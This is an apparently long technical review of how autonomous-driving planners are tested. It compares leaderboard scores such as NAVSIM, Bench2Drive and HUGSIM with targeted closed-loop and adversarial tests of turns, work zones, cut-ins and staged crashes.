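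The modular and end-to-end autopilots had similar kinds of faults, but the end-to-end ones had more, even though they drove slowly. Both groups did best at merging. Six of the eight autopilots were too cautious to change lanes when it was safe. Traffic violations were common at yield signs. The modular autopilots did better overall at traffic lights.

The comparison shows that end-to-end autopilots also had trouble judging gaps, and that critical tests developed for one kind of autopilot can reveal faults in the other. It doesn't show that end-to-end driving is inherently worse, because each group had only four autopilots and the groups differ in age, training and amount of engineering. The end-to-end autopilots also differed widely from one another, since only InterFuser changed lanes in CCTest.

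### How far the results apply

The low top speeds probably hide some faults. InterFuser needs a gap of 24 metres to cross from a standstill at the yield sign, which is 4.8 seconds at its top speed of 5 m/s. If the approaching car drove at 50 km/h, it would cover 67 metres in that time, so InterFuser would have to notice it and judge its speed from almost three times as far away. An autopilot that sees well at 24 metres but poorly at 67 would pass at the lower speed and fail at the higher one. Both the Leaderboard and CCTest would miss this fault, because the autopilots drive slowly in both.

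All the results come from one simulator, and CCTest used only a few road layouts. Li and colleagues chose version 1.0 of the Leaderboard because the developers of the four autopilots had used it, although version 2.0 was already available. The autopilots are research systems from before 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how the best current planners would perform, let alone commercial driverless cars.

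Li and colleagues were also evaluating their own method. They chose the four situations and decided what counted as a failure, and both choices favour CCTest in a count of the critical faults each test finds. But they did the additional runs that exposed the red-light problem and reported the results openly. They conclude that developers need both kinds of test, and the faults they found support this even if the exact failure rates depend on their choices.

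Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark by Jia and colleagues, might do better than the CARLA Leaderboard in this comparison because it scores merging and giving way separately, which would reveal a general weakness in either. But with five routes per situation, it could still miss a fault like MILE's, which appears only when the approaching car is about 10 metres away.

*CCTest*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Sifakis and Yan, presents the method as a software tool, which should make it easier for others to use. But as of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full comparison with newer autopilots.

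## Why do driving models that score near human level fail simple turns?

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026) tested newer planners than those in the CARLA comparison on simple left and right turns at ordinary junctions. Four of them score 88.6 to 91.7 on NAVSIM's extended score, EPDMS, where human drivers score 94.5. When the same four controlled a car in simulation, they completed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the planner and the simulator.

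### 269 ordinary turns

The turns come from three simulators: AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. Each rebuilds recorded drives in 3D and draws what the car's cameras would see from wherever the planner takes it, so the tests are closed-loop. Gao and colleagues found 57 turns in AlpaSim, 113 in Odyssey and 99 in HUGSIM where the human driver had turned about 90 degrees at a crossroads or T-junction. In HUGSIM, each planner drives every turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or 3° off course.

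The test oracle judges the car from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres past it. The car fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. It can cross lane markings or run a red light without failing, because the test covers only turning. If another vehicle causes a crash, the oracle discards the turn, which removes the most obvious false rejections.

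Gao and colleagues tested six released planners and one of their own, Lao Siji. They built Lao Siji from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane but cannot turn at junctions (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Lao Siji*). The table gives the percentage of turns each planner passed. An asterisk marks the simulator on which a planner's developers had trained it or reported results.

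| Planner | EPDMS | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54* |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66* | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54* | 41 | 51 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 76* | 56 | 47 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The last row, a replay of recorded human driving, probably understates how well people turn. On HUGSIM, the replay can't react to the vehicles that the simulator adds, and all its failures are collisions with them. On Odyssey, it fails only when a corner of the car crosses the edge of the mapped road, always by less than 0.8 metres.

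Traffic explains few of the planners' failures, since the car hit no other vehicle in about nine out of ten failed turns. Unfamiliar simulated images don't explain them well either, because most planners manage straight roads in the same simulator. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and Lao Siji complete 87% to 91% of Odyssey's straight stretches that are about as long as a turn, but only 33% to 56% of its turns. UniAD and AutoVLA have more general trouble, completing only 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

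The exact pass rates still depend on the set-up. Each simulator has its own controller, the program that steers the car along the plan. When Gao and colleagues used a different controller on Odyssey, Lao Siji completed only 6 of 12 turns it had driven cleanly before. Lao Siji also ranks first on Odyssey mainly because it reaches more junctions. Leaving the route at one junction usually ends the drive, so the planner misses all the later turns. On the 46 turns that every planner reached, Lao Siji came fifth with a pass rate of 47%, though the differences between planners were small enough to be due to chance.

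### Why NAVSIM did not show the problem

NAVSIM's test set has plenty of turns. In 2,406 of its scenes, the human driver turns by at least 30° within four seconds. Gao and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it turned at least half as far as the driver, in the same direction, and broke none of NAVSIM's rules on collisions, leaving the road, driving direction and traffic lights. This criterion is stricter than the one in the simulators, which allows running a red light. The four planners other than Lao Siji that have an EPDMS in the table succeeded in 86% to 95% of these scenes.

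The planners score so well because every scene starts from a position that a human driver had reached. In about half of the turning scenes, the car is already partway round the corner, and the planners continue the turn 99% to 100% of the time. In closed-loop driving, a small mistake leads to a view that rarely appeared in training, which makes another mistake more likely. Cao and colleagues noted that the first version of NAVSIM does not account for such compounding errors. Their second stage still scores one plan at a time, and the EPDMS values in the table do not include that stage.

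A four-second plan can also end before a mistake has any consequences. In one scene, the human driver turned 50° to the right. A version of garage that receives no route information planned to drive almost straight on, but it was still on the road after four seconds and scored 0.95. The normal version made the turn and scored 0.98. Removing the route information lowered garage's EPDMS over the whole test set by less than half a point, but in the three simulators it lowered the share of turns passed by 7 to 29 percentage points.

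*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) gives another sign that a planner can score well on NAVSIM while reacting to little. It replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot, which describes the road but not the current traffic. This version scored 91.1 on PDMS, NAVSIM's original score, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras. The same change lowered the score far more on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

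### Four planners, three rankings

A benchmark with inflated scores could still rank planners in the right order. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that planners with a higher PDMS tend to score higher on Bench2Drive, though some pairs rank in the opposite order there.

For turns, one can compare the rankings of the four released planners that have an EPDMS. Spearman's rank correlation is

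ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a planner's two ranks and n is the number of planners. It is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n = 4, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/10.

| Planner | Rank by EPDMS | Turns, AlpaSim | Turns, Odyssey | Turns, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DrivoR | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| AutoVLA | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
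| garage | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Σd² | | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| ρ | | −1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

On AlpaSim, the order is exactly reversed. On HUGSIM, it is nearly the same as on NAVSIM.

Four planners are too few to show much, however. They can finish in only 24 orders, so if the orders were random, a perfect match or reversal would occur one time in 12, and a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction one time in three. The pass rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals on AlpaSim of 2% to 18% for WA-JEPA, 3% to 24% for DrivoR and 7% to 30% for AutoVLA, so the true order of these three could easily be different. Leaving out garage changes the correlation on Odyssey from −0.4 to +0.5. In their paper on Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues noticed that NAVSIM and the simulators order planners differently, but they chose not to calculate a rank correlation from six models.

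The changing sign may have more to do with where each planner was developed than with NAVSIM. The two planners with the highest EPDMS, WA-JEPA and DrivoR, are the two whose developers had reported results on HUGSIM. The developers of garage, which has the lowest EPDMS, had worked with AlpaSim. Five of the seven planners have such a "home" simulator, and each passes its largest share of turns there. On average, these five pass 64% of turns at home and 36% elsewhere.

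A planner can have a home advantage without being trained on the test scenes. WA-JEPA and DrivoR were not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, but their developers may have kept the versions that scored best there. For DrivoR and garage, the advantage is not statistically clear against every other simulator. UniAD still passes 57% of the turns on HUGSIM, though none of the three simulators is its home, so HUGSIM's turns may suit more planners.

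### Two planners with the same HUGSIM score

Closed-loop driving is not enough to reveal the fault if the benchmark reports only an average. The simulator's makers define its overall score in *HUGSIM* (2024):

HD-Score = R × average over time of [NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C) / 7]

R is the share of the route the car completes, and the other components are the same as in NAVSIM's PDMS. A car that cuts a corner and spends 2 seconds of a 40-second drive off the road loses only 5% of its score if it hits nothing and completes the route.

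Most of the score depends on how the car handles added traffic. Of the 436 scenarios listed in *PlanWAM* (2026), 80 are easy, with no added vehicles, and 157 are medium, typically with one added vehicle moving at constant speed. The 96 hard scenarios have more obstructive vehicles, and in the 103 extreme ones, vehicles try to intercept the car. The recorded human drive can't react to added vehicles, so it scores 0.15 in scenarios that have them, compared with 0.88 in the rest. Since 81% of the scenarios add vehicles, its overall score would be about 0.29, well below the scores of the best planners.

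Failed turns account for much less of the lost score, between 8% and 12% for garage, WA-JEPA and Lao Siji. A planner that scores 0.46 would gain only 0.04 to 0.06 if it recovered all of that loss.

WA-JEPA and garage score almost the same on HUGSIM (0.461 and 0.457), but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%. When WA-JEPA fails, it usually drives past the turn, while garage more often leaves the road or stalls. The gap of 17 percentage points is uncertain, because HUGSIM's 99 turns lie at only 22 places and the intervals overlap (51% to 83% for WA-JEPA and 34% to 67% for garage).

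Testing a single planner, garage, with and without route information gives clearer evidence. Removing that information cuts its pass rate on HUGSIM turns from 51% to 23%, but lowers its HD-Score only from 0.457 to 0.407. The HD-Scores alone would give readers little reason to suspect such a large change.

Anyone who looked at individual drives could have seen the failures in turns. The HUGSIM paper had already noted that planners often steer at the wrong angle in turns. But later papers usually split HUGSIM results by difficulty or by the source of the recordings, if at all. *WA-JEPA* (2026), for example, reports the planner's results at each of the four difficulty levels but not how often it completes a turn.

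An average score can be more sensitive to how well a model turns when the model makes fewer other mistakes. Lao Siji scores 0.907 out of 1 on AlpaSim, and scenes with turns account for half of the 0.093 it loses.

### A few degrees at the junction

To find out why turns fail, Gao and colleagues compared different starts of the same HUGSIM turn. Most planners passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of the turns. The car's approach rarely showed which would happen. Ten metres before the junction, the car was heading within 2° of the successful drives in four out of five starts, but two in five of these still failed. In pairs of one failed and one successful drive, the failed drive was further off course in about half of the pairs before the junction, but in 82% of them 5 metres past its entry.

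This comparison shows only that heading errors and failures occur together. To test whether the errors cause the failures, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a planner normally passes and moved or rotated the car at the entry to the junction. The table shows how many of these runs failed.

| Change at the entry | garage, AlpaSim | Lao Siji, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the car 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
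| Rotate it 2° towards the inside | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate it 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotate it 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A rotation of 4° towards a planner's weak side makes it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it would otherwise pass. Which side is weak depends on the planner and the simulator's controller. The sideways shift has almost no effect, but it is a much smaller disturbance, since a car that drives 10 metres at 4° to its intended path ends up 70 cm to the side. The test therefore doesn't show that errors in position are harmless. For Lao Siji and UniAD, the car did tend to be further to one side when it entered the junction in drives that failed.

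The second experiment instead started with turns that planners had failed. Before each plan reached the controller, the researchers rotated it by the car's current heading error, measured against the human driver's path. The typical correction was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. These corrections fixed 36 of the 71 failed turns: 7 of 10 by garage and 9 of 19 by Lao Siji on AlpaSim, and 20 of 42 by three planners on Odyssey.

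To test whether the correction helped merely by disturbing the plans, the researchers rotated each plan by the same angle but chose left or right at random. This fixed only 3 of the 71 turns. Correcting the car's sideways position as well as its heading fixed no more turns than correcting the heading alone.

The direction of the correction therefore matters, at least for these turns. The 42 turns on Odyssey were all cases where the car had run wide, which is the kind of failure a better heading is most likely to fix. A real car also couldn't use this correction, because it has no recording of a human driver's path to follow.

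Gao and colleagues also tested some simpler explanations, including late turn instructions, inaccurate routes, infrequent replanning and flaws in the simulated images, but none accounted for the failures. They could not rule out that some cars fail because they enter the junction too fast. When its speed was capped at the human driver's, Lao Siji completed 5 of 17 Odyssey turns it had previously failed, compared with 1 of 20 after a control change.

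### Planners that ignore the instruction to turn

WA-JEPA and DrivoR often drive straight past a turn on HUGSIM, and small heading errors do not explain why. Both receive an instruction to go left, right or straight on. At T-junctions, changing WA-JEPA's instruction from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree.

WA-JEPA could learn to drive well on NAVSIM without using the navigation instruction. In most of its training turns, the car's past motion shows that it is about to turn, and the camera images usually supply the other information the model needs. When Gao and colleagues told WA-JEPA to go straight in 300 of NAVSIM's turning scenes, it followed the recorded turn in 279. At a junction where the road also continues ahead, the images don't show which way the route goes, so the planner needs the instruction.

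DrivoR follows the instruction to turn mainly at low speed. NAVSIM's turning scenes come from drivers who had already slowed down, whereas DrivoR was typically travelling at 8.6 m/s when it reached the HUGSIM turns it missed. When the researchers told DrivoR that it was travelling at only 2 m/s in 110 of these missed turns, it began to turn in 63 and passed 33. When they actually slowed the car to 2.5 m/s, it also began to turn in 63 but passed only 13, because it often stalled or hit the kerb.

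### Training a planner to turn

Lao Siji shows that training can greatly improve turning. Gao and colleagues left openpilot's image-processing network unchanged and retrained 5% of the system's parameters in two stages. They first trained the planner on recordings of human drivers. Then they had it drive in AlpaSim scenes that are not in the test, while a program with access to the map marked a path back to the lane from each position it reached. They added these examples to the training data, retrained the planner and repeated the process, a method called DAgger.

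| Turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After both stages | 76% | 56% | 47% |

The pass rate on AlpaSim was 51% after the first stage of training alone. When the final training omitted the examples with a marked path back, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each simulator, so part of the improvement came from the model learning to correct its own errors.

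Lao Siji's fixed rules for choosing its speed also raised its benchmark score without clearly helping with turns. Removing them lowered its AlpaSim score from 0.908 to 0.785, but its pass rate for turns changed so little that the difference could be due to chance.

The remaining failures seemed to come from small errors at junctions, so Gao and colleagues next trained the planner to correct them. They pushed the car off its line near and inside junctions and trained the planner to return to it. On 27 AlpaSim turns with an artificial push, the retrained planner recovered in 23, while a control planner trained for equally long without the new data recovered in 14. On turns without a push, the retrained planner was no better than the control on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

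During the extra training, the planner received accurate routes and learned to rely on them more. Odyssey's routes can be metres outside the lane at corners. The researchers tested the retrained planner on 12 Odyssey turns that Lao Siji had driven cleanly before the extra training. The planner managed only 2 with Odyssey's own routes, but 11 with accurate ones.

They then deliberately made the routes inaccurate during training. Two versions of this training raised the pass rate on Odyssey by 8 and 9 percentage points, averaged over three training runs each, but longer training may explain the gain. One control trained for twice as long as another, with no new data, and passed 9 percentage points more of the Odyssey turns. None of the planners trained on inaccurate routes was clearly better than this longer control on any simulator, though the longer control exists for only one of the three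 runs.

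## Do other targeted tests confirm the leaderboard rankings?

Other targeted tests usually don't confirm the leaderboard rankings, though the evidence is weaker than some of the papers suggest. In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the planner with the higher benchmark score did no better than the other planner in the targeted test, and often did worse. But most of these studies compare only two planners, often with nearly equal benchmark scores.

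SafeBench, a testing platform from 2022, had already run the same driving agents through both ordinary and generated dangerous situations in CARLA. It reported a trade-off between performance in the two.

### Work zones and hidden pedestrians

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners on 100 new routes in the style of Bench2Drive. Seventy-five of the routes pass through work zones, where barrels and cones mark a different lane. On ten routes a pedestrian steps into the road without warning, and on fifteen a bus, building or construction vehicle hides someone from view until late.

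LEAD drives with cameras, lidar and radar. Its published Bench2Drive score of 94.7 was higher than any score on the official leaderboard in June, but *MOVER* (2026) had reached 96.5 by November. SimLingo uses only cameras and a small language model.

| | Routes | LEAD, score | SimLingo, score | LEAD, success | SimLingo, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 94.7 | 85.1 | 82% | 67% |
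| Work zones | 75 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 35% | 40% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.6 | 55.8 | 40% | 60% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.7 | 69.7 | 47% | 80% |
| All new routes | 100 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 37% | 48% |

LEAD's ten-point lead disappeared on the new routes, where the ranking depends on the mix of cases. LEAD has the higher driving score in work zones, but SimLingo is well ahead on the other 25 routes. If the three groups of routes counted equally, SimLingo would score 52.9 and LEAD 41.1. Sahu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the scores for the smaller groups are based on only a handful of routes.

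The individual failures are more informative than the totals. Seven of the nine routes on which a planner ran a red light were in clear daylight, so poor visibility was not the main reason. In one stormy night scene, both planners hit a child running across the road. LEAD hit the child at 21 km/h after the child had been visible to it for 1.2 seconds, and SimLingo did so at 36 km/h after 0.65 seconds. At 21 km/h, a car covers 7 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it can stop in about 5 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. LEAD could probably have stopped, but it alternated between braking and accelerating. With the same reaction time and braking, SimLingo needed 11 metres to stop and had 6.5, so its mistake was approaching too fast for the conditions.

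Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter "SafeDriving Score", on which LEAD gets 11.9 and SimLingo 15.3. The score multiplies a safety part by a comfort part. On the safety part, LEAD gets 36.9 and SimLingo 37.6, close to their ordinary driving scores. Jerky driving therefore accounts for most of the drop from their ordinary scores, and for most of the gap between the two planners.

Another test of work zones, *WorkIng* (2026), did not show which of its two planners was better. Small versions of UniAD and VAD got driving scores of 0.65 and 0.63 in a single run over 85 routes, and the researchers declined to rank them on this result.

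### Hazards edited into real scenes

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to insert one hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a blocked lane, into each of a set of real scenes from nuScenes. The test has 3,181 edited scenes and 21 kinds of hazard. Each planner gets the scene with and without the hazard, with the same route command and record of past motion. People inspected 168 of the accepted edits and approved 163, so bad images explain few of the planners' failures.

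The human driver's recorded path may run through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the right answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark the area the car must avoid. A plan scores 0 if it enters this area. Otherwise, its score is its distance from the area divided by the required clearance, capped at 1. The planner's hazard clearance compliance is its average score over all scenes.

None of the seven planners did well. ST-P3, a design from 2022, scored highest with 21.03%, while VAD scored 13.89% and AutoVLA 10.37%. DrivoR, one of the leaders on NAVSIM, came last with 4.86%. Its plans entered the forbidden area in 92% of scenes and changed least when the hazard appeared, by 1.25 metres on average. That fits the earlier experiment in which DrivoR kept most of its NAVSIM score without live camera images.

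The main weakness is that this open-loop test scores only one plan, and a car that plans to drive on may still brake in its next plan. The area is also fixed, so a path that reaches it after a pedestrian would have left still counts as unsafe. A planner can also do well without detecting any hazard, because a slow or short path enters fewer of them. ST-P3 and VAD come from research on nuScenes, whereas DrivoR was developed mainly with recordings from other cars and cameras. Some of DrivoR's deficit may therefore come from being tested on unfamiliar data, which also put planners at a disadvantage in the turning tests.

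### Cut-ins and sudden braking

Pal and colleagues used their traffic generator to compare Diffusion Planner with SSDS-DP, their own variant of it, in 25 scenes from nuPlan. Without an attacking car, SSDS-DP scored 84.7 and Diffusion Planner 80.5. When an attacking car braked and cut in, SSDS-DP fell to 54.0 and Diffusion Planner to 67.3. Pal and colleagues conclude that SSDS-DP was less robust, even though it was the stronger planner without an attacker.

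This is weaker evidence than it sounds. SSDS-DP was ahead on these 25 hand-picked scenes, but each planner leads on three of nuPlan's six standard tests. Their at-fault collision rates under attack were 26% and 23%, a difference of less than one scene in 25. SSDS-DP lost more, largely because it came close to crashing more often. Neither planner tried to steer around the other car in the cut-in and braking scenes.

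Zeng and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner. Flow Planner is nominally ahead on nuPlan. Its six scores in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) range from 70.4 to 90.4, while Pal and colleagues' reproduced scores for Diffusion Planner range from 69.3 to 89.9. Zeng and colleagues tested both planners on recorded scenes from nuScenes and from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for testing planners, and then on the same scenes with a generated attack added. A separate check had confirmed that the ego vehicle could avoid a collision in every generated scene. The table shows how often each planner left the road or caused a crash.

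| Scenes | Number | Diffusion Planner | Flow Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, unaltered | 100 | 0% | 2% |
| nuScenes, with attack | 100 | 6% | 17% |
| CommonRoad, unaltered | 100 | 3% | 4% |
| CommonRoad, with attack | 100 | 13% | 18% |
| CommonRoad, standard braking | 82 | 9% | 14% |
| CommonRoad, harder braking | 82 | 28% | 57% |
| nuScenes, standard cut-in | 62 | 2% | 9% |
| nuScenes, harder cut-in | 62 | 15% | 58% |

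The planners score almost the same on the unaltered scenes but differ by 29 to 43 percentage points under the hardest attacks. In the harder braking scenes, the car in front brakes to a standstill. In the harder cut-ins, the attacker changes lanes and then brakes to a standstill. Flow Planner can apparently handle a car that slows down, but it handles one that stops much less often.

The failure rates depend on how severe the testers make the attack, so little can be learned from them about ordinary traffic. The order of the planners is more informative because it is the same in every row. But only two planners were compared, and both were tested outside their training data. On CommonRoad, each scene also started from a path that Diffusion Planner had produced, which may have helped that planner. On the 100 nuScenes attacks, the 95% intervals for the failure rate are 2% to 10% for Diffusion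 Planner and 11% to 24% for Flow Planner.

### Staged crashes

NeuroNCAP, a 2024 test, takes its scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars. A planner drives through a photorealistic reconstruction of a nuScenes scene and meets a vehicle that is stopped, oncoming or crossing from the side. Gao and colleagues cite collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested two newer planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, on the same test, NeuroNCAP. DiffusionDrive is slightly better on the ordinary nuScenes measures, with a displacement error of 0.57 metres against 0.61 and fewer predicted collisions. But its crash rate on NeuroNCAP was higher, at 37.5% against 28.0%. These official rates give the three kinds of crash equal weight. If every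 run counted equally, DiffusionDrive's rate would be 29%, because it hit only 7% of the stopped vehicles but about half of the crossing ones.

Seyam and colleagues also checked whether the planner had detected the other vehicle before each crash. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner recognised it in at least half of the relevant frames. By this rule, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes, and with other thresholds the share ranged from 89% to 98%. DiffusionDrive's crashes are therefore mostly due to what it does after detecting the other vehicle, which a test of object detection would not measure.

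Gao and colleagues cite a larger test, NavSafe-∞ (2026), with 28 kinds of dangerous event. The best of 20 learned planners handled 62% of the cases, and a rule-based planner handled 81%. Planners with higher open-loop scores did not reliably do better on the test.

Rule-based planners have some advantages in simulation. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that on nuPlan, rule-based planners receive true positions instead of camera images. PDM-Closed, the best known of them, also chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners lost points when the simulated traffic behaved more realistically. A lead of 19 percentage points over learned planners in simulation may therefore shrink on a real road.

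### When the order survives

The studies also show some agreement between leaderboard rankings and targeted tests, though this rarely appears in their abstracts. The table compares how several pairs of systems rank on a benchmark and in a targeted test.

| Pair | Ahead on the benchmark | Ahead in the targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| LEAD and SimLingo | LEAD, by 9.6 points (Bench2Drive) | SimLingo, by 1 point |
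| DrivoR and AutoVLA | DrivoR, by 4.2 points (NAVSIM) | AutoVLA, 10.4% against 4.9% compliance |
| SSDS-DP and Diffusion Planner | Level on six tests (nuPlan) | Diffusion Planner, by 13 points |
| Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner | Flow Planner, by about a point (nuPlan) | Diffusion Planner, by 5 to 43 percentage points |
| DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive, by 3 to 4 cm (nuScenes) | SparseDrive, 28% against 37.5% collisions |
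| DiffusionDrive and UniAD | DiffusionDrive, by 4.7 points (NAVSIM) | DiffusionDrive, 37.5% against 89% collisions |
| Best rule-based and best learned planner | Rule-based, by 2 points (NAVSIM's navhard) | Rule-based, 81% against 62% success |

DiffusionDrive is a newer design than UniAD and beats it on both tests. The comparison is rough, because the collision rates come from different papers and the developers trained separate versions for the two datasets. Rule-based planners also come first on both navhard and NavSafe-∞. This is consistent with *RAD-LAD* (2026), which notes that many leading learned planners struggle to match the rule-based PDM-Closed on closed-loop benchmarks. In the CARLA comparison, LMDrive ranked near the bottom on each test.

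Benchmarks thus seem better at separating old designs from new ones than at ranking this year's leaders. In three of the table's reversals, the original scores were either effectively tied or so close that a slightly different benchmark might also have reversed the order. Only LEAD and SimLingo were originally far apart, and their new order is the least certain.

Published studies probably also overstate how often rankings reverse, because a new targeted test is easier to publish if it upsets a ranking. A fairer estimate would need perhaps twenty planners, all run on the same benchmark and targeted test, with the comparison fixed in advance. NavSafe-∞ comes closest to that number of planners.

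### Waymo's long-tail set and its rater score

A dataset can also concentrate on rare situations from real driving, like the one released in 2025 by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WOD-E2E*) found the scenes by writing rules for nine kinds of difficulty, such as road works, animals on the road and aggressive cut-ins, and by using a language model to search for unusual objects. This selected 6,888 miles from one batch of 6.4 million, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of the selection, or about 0.03% of the original miles. The finished set has 4,021 segments.

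In many of these scenes, several responses are reasonable, so the distance from one recorded path is a poor measure. Xu and colleagues had trained raters pick the moment at which the problem becomes visible and choose three possible five-second paths. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a serious fault, such as a near miss or a broken traffic law, and 1 for a minor one, such as needless braking. The score of a planner, called the Rater Feedback Score, depends on how close its path is to these three. After 3 seconds and again after 5, each rated path offers

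s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

points, where s is the path's rating and r is the planner's distance from it relative to a tolerance. At speeds above 11 m/s, the tolerance after 3 seconds is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind. After 5 seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The larger of the two ratios counts as r. The planner gets the best offer at each time, and the final score is the average of the two, but never less than 4.

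Suppose a path is rated 10, and a planner is 0.9 metres to the side of it after 3 seconds and 2.7 metres to the side after 5. The planner gets the full 10 points at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, r is 1.5, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The average, 6.6, is its score for the scene unless one of the other two paths gives it a higher one. A planner that turns right where all three rated paths turn left still gets 4.

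The rater score showed differences that the average displacement error had hidden. The two measures agreed only loosely across 19 entries. The planner WayNet had one of the smallest errors but a much lower rater score than most of the others.

### How a hard test becomes another benchmark

The rater score soon developed the same problems as earlier benchmarks. Scores are close together: the published entries that Xu and colleagues discuss range from 7.54 to 7.99 points, and a later one reached 8.06. Developers can also train for the score directly. Poutine's developers, whose planner scored 7.99, used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

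In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the score saturated. It has not reached its ceiling of 10, so they can only mean that the score no longer separates the leaders well. They built an alternative, FluidTest, in which people judge whether the planner's path adds any threat that the human driver's did not. A team of AI agents then assigns each threat to one of 32 types, and people settle the unclear cases.

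On 151 of Waymo's long-tail scenes, Poutine's plans added a threat in 65%, RAP's in 51%, and those of VMA, Sun and colleagues' own planner, in 53%. Of the plans with the highest rater scores, 40% still added a threat. In one scene, a cyclist approached from the left and the human driver gave way. The planner didn't give way but received 10 points, because the raters had given 10 to a path that didn't give way either. In another scene, VMA's plan headed for the edge of the road in a sharp turn and still got full marks, because the formula measures only distance from the rated path.

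However, a "threat" here can be a fault in the general quality of driving rather than a likely crash. Such faults are the largest group, and Poutine had them in 33% of scenes. Poutine created a risk of collision in 17% of scenes, and RAP did so in 9%. The human driver is perfect by definition, because a plan can fail only if it is worse than the driver's. The three annotators who agreed well with one another were all researchers on the project, and two others without that background agreed less.

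Sun and colleagues also argue that a good test should identify the same scenes as hard for different planners. By their method, Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP did. When they compared each planner's worst tenth of scenes by rater score, the overlap was only 25%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because longer lists overlap more by chance. Poutine added a threat in 80 of the 151 scenes, so a random list would share about 53% of its scenes with Poutine's, while two random tenths would share 10%. When Sun and colleagues took the worst half by rater score, the overlap was 70%, almost as high as with their own method.

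FluidTest's ranking differs most clearly from the ranking by displacement error, since Poutine is closest to the human path on average but adds the most threats. The FluidTest ranking matches the rater-score ranking for the only two systems with both figures. VMA scores 8.06 points, against 7.89 for the version of Poutine in the study, and adds fewer threats.

The scenes in Waymo's set are as rare and difficult as before, but the single average score has become less useful. It lets a safe plan in one scene make up for a dangerous one in another. FluidTest also has a headline score and a leaderboard, so developers may start training for those too. Sun and colleagues plan to keep its test scenes hidden and change them over time, which should slow this.

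### Does adversarial training spoil normal driving?

If planners fail in rare situations because their training data contained few of them, developers can add more. The planner may then learn to brake unnecessarily. Two studies checked for this, and both found that ordinary driving stayed about as safe or became safer, though it was slower in one.

Seyam and colleagues generated separate attacks against each of their two planners. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and fed it exact positions instead of images, which let them calculate how to change an attacker's motion to cause a crash. They then computed an escape path for each attack and discarded the 15% that had none. They trained each planner on ordinary nuScenes data mixed with videos of its 50 remaining scenes, for which the escape path was the right answer.

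SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. On normal nuScenes scenes, predicted collisions stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the displacement error rose by at most 6 centimetres. The nuScenes test is open-loop, so it rules out a large drop in performance but can't show whether the car now hesitates at every junction.

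The attacks used in training also had to suit the planner. DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes still crashed in 30.8% of runs. In scenes from another generator, Challenger, the correct path passes close to the attacker without changing in response. After training on those scenes, DiffusionDrive did much better on Challenger's own open-loop test but no better on NeuroNCAP, where it crashed in 38.8% of runs. The results of two adversarial tests can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from a benchmark's.

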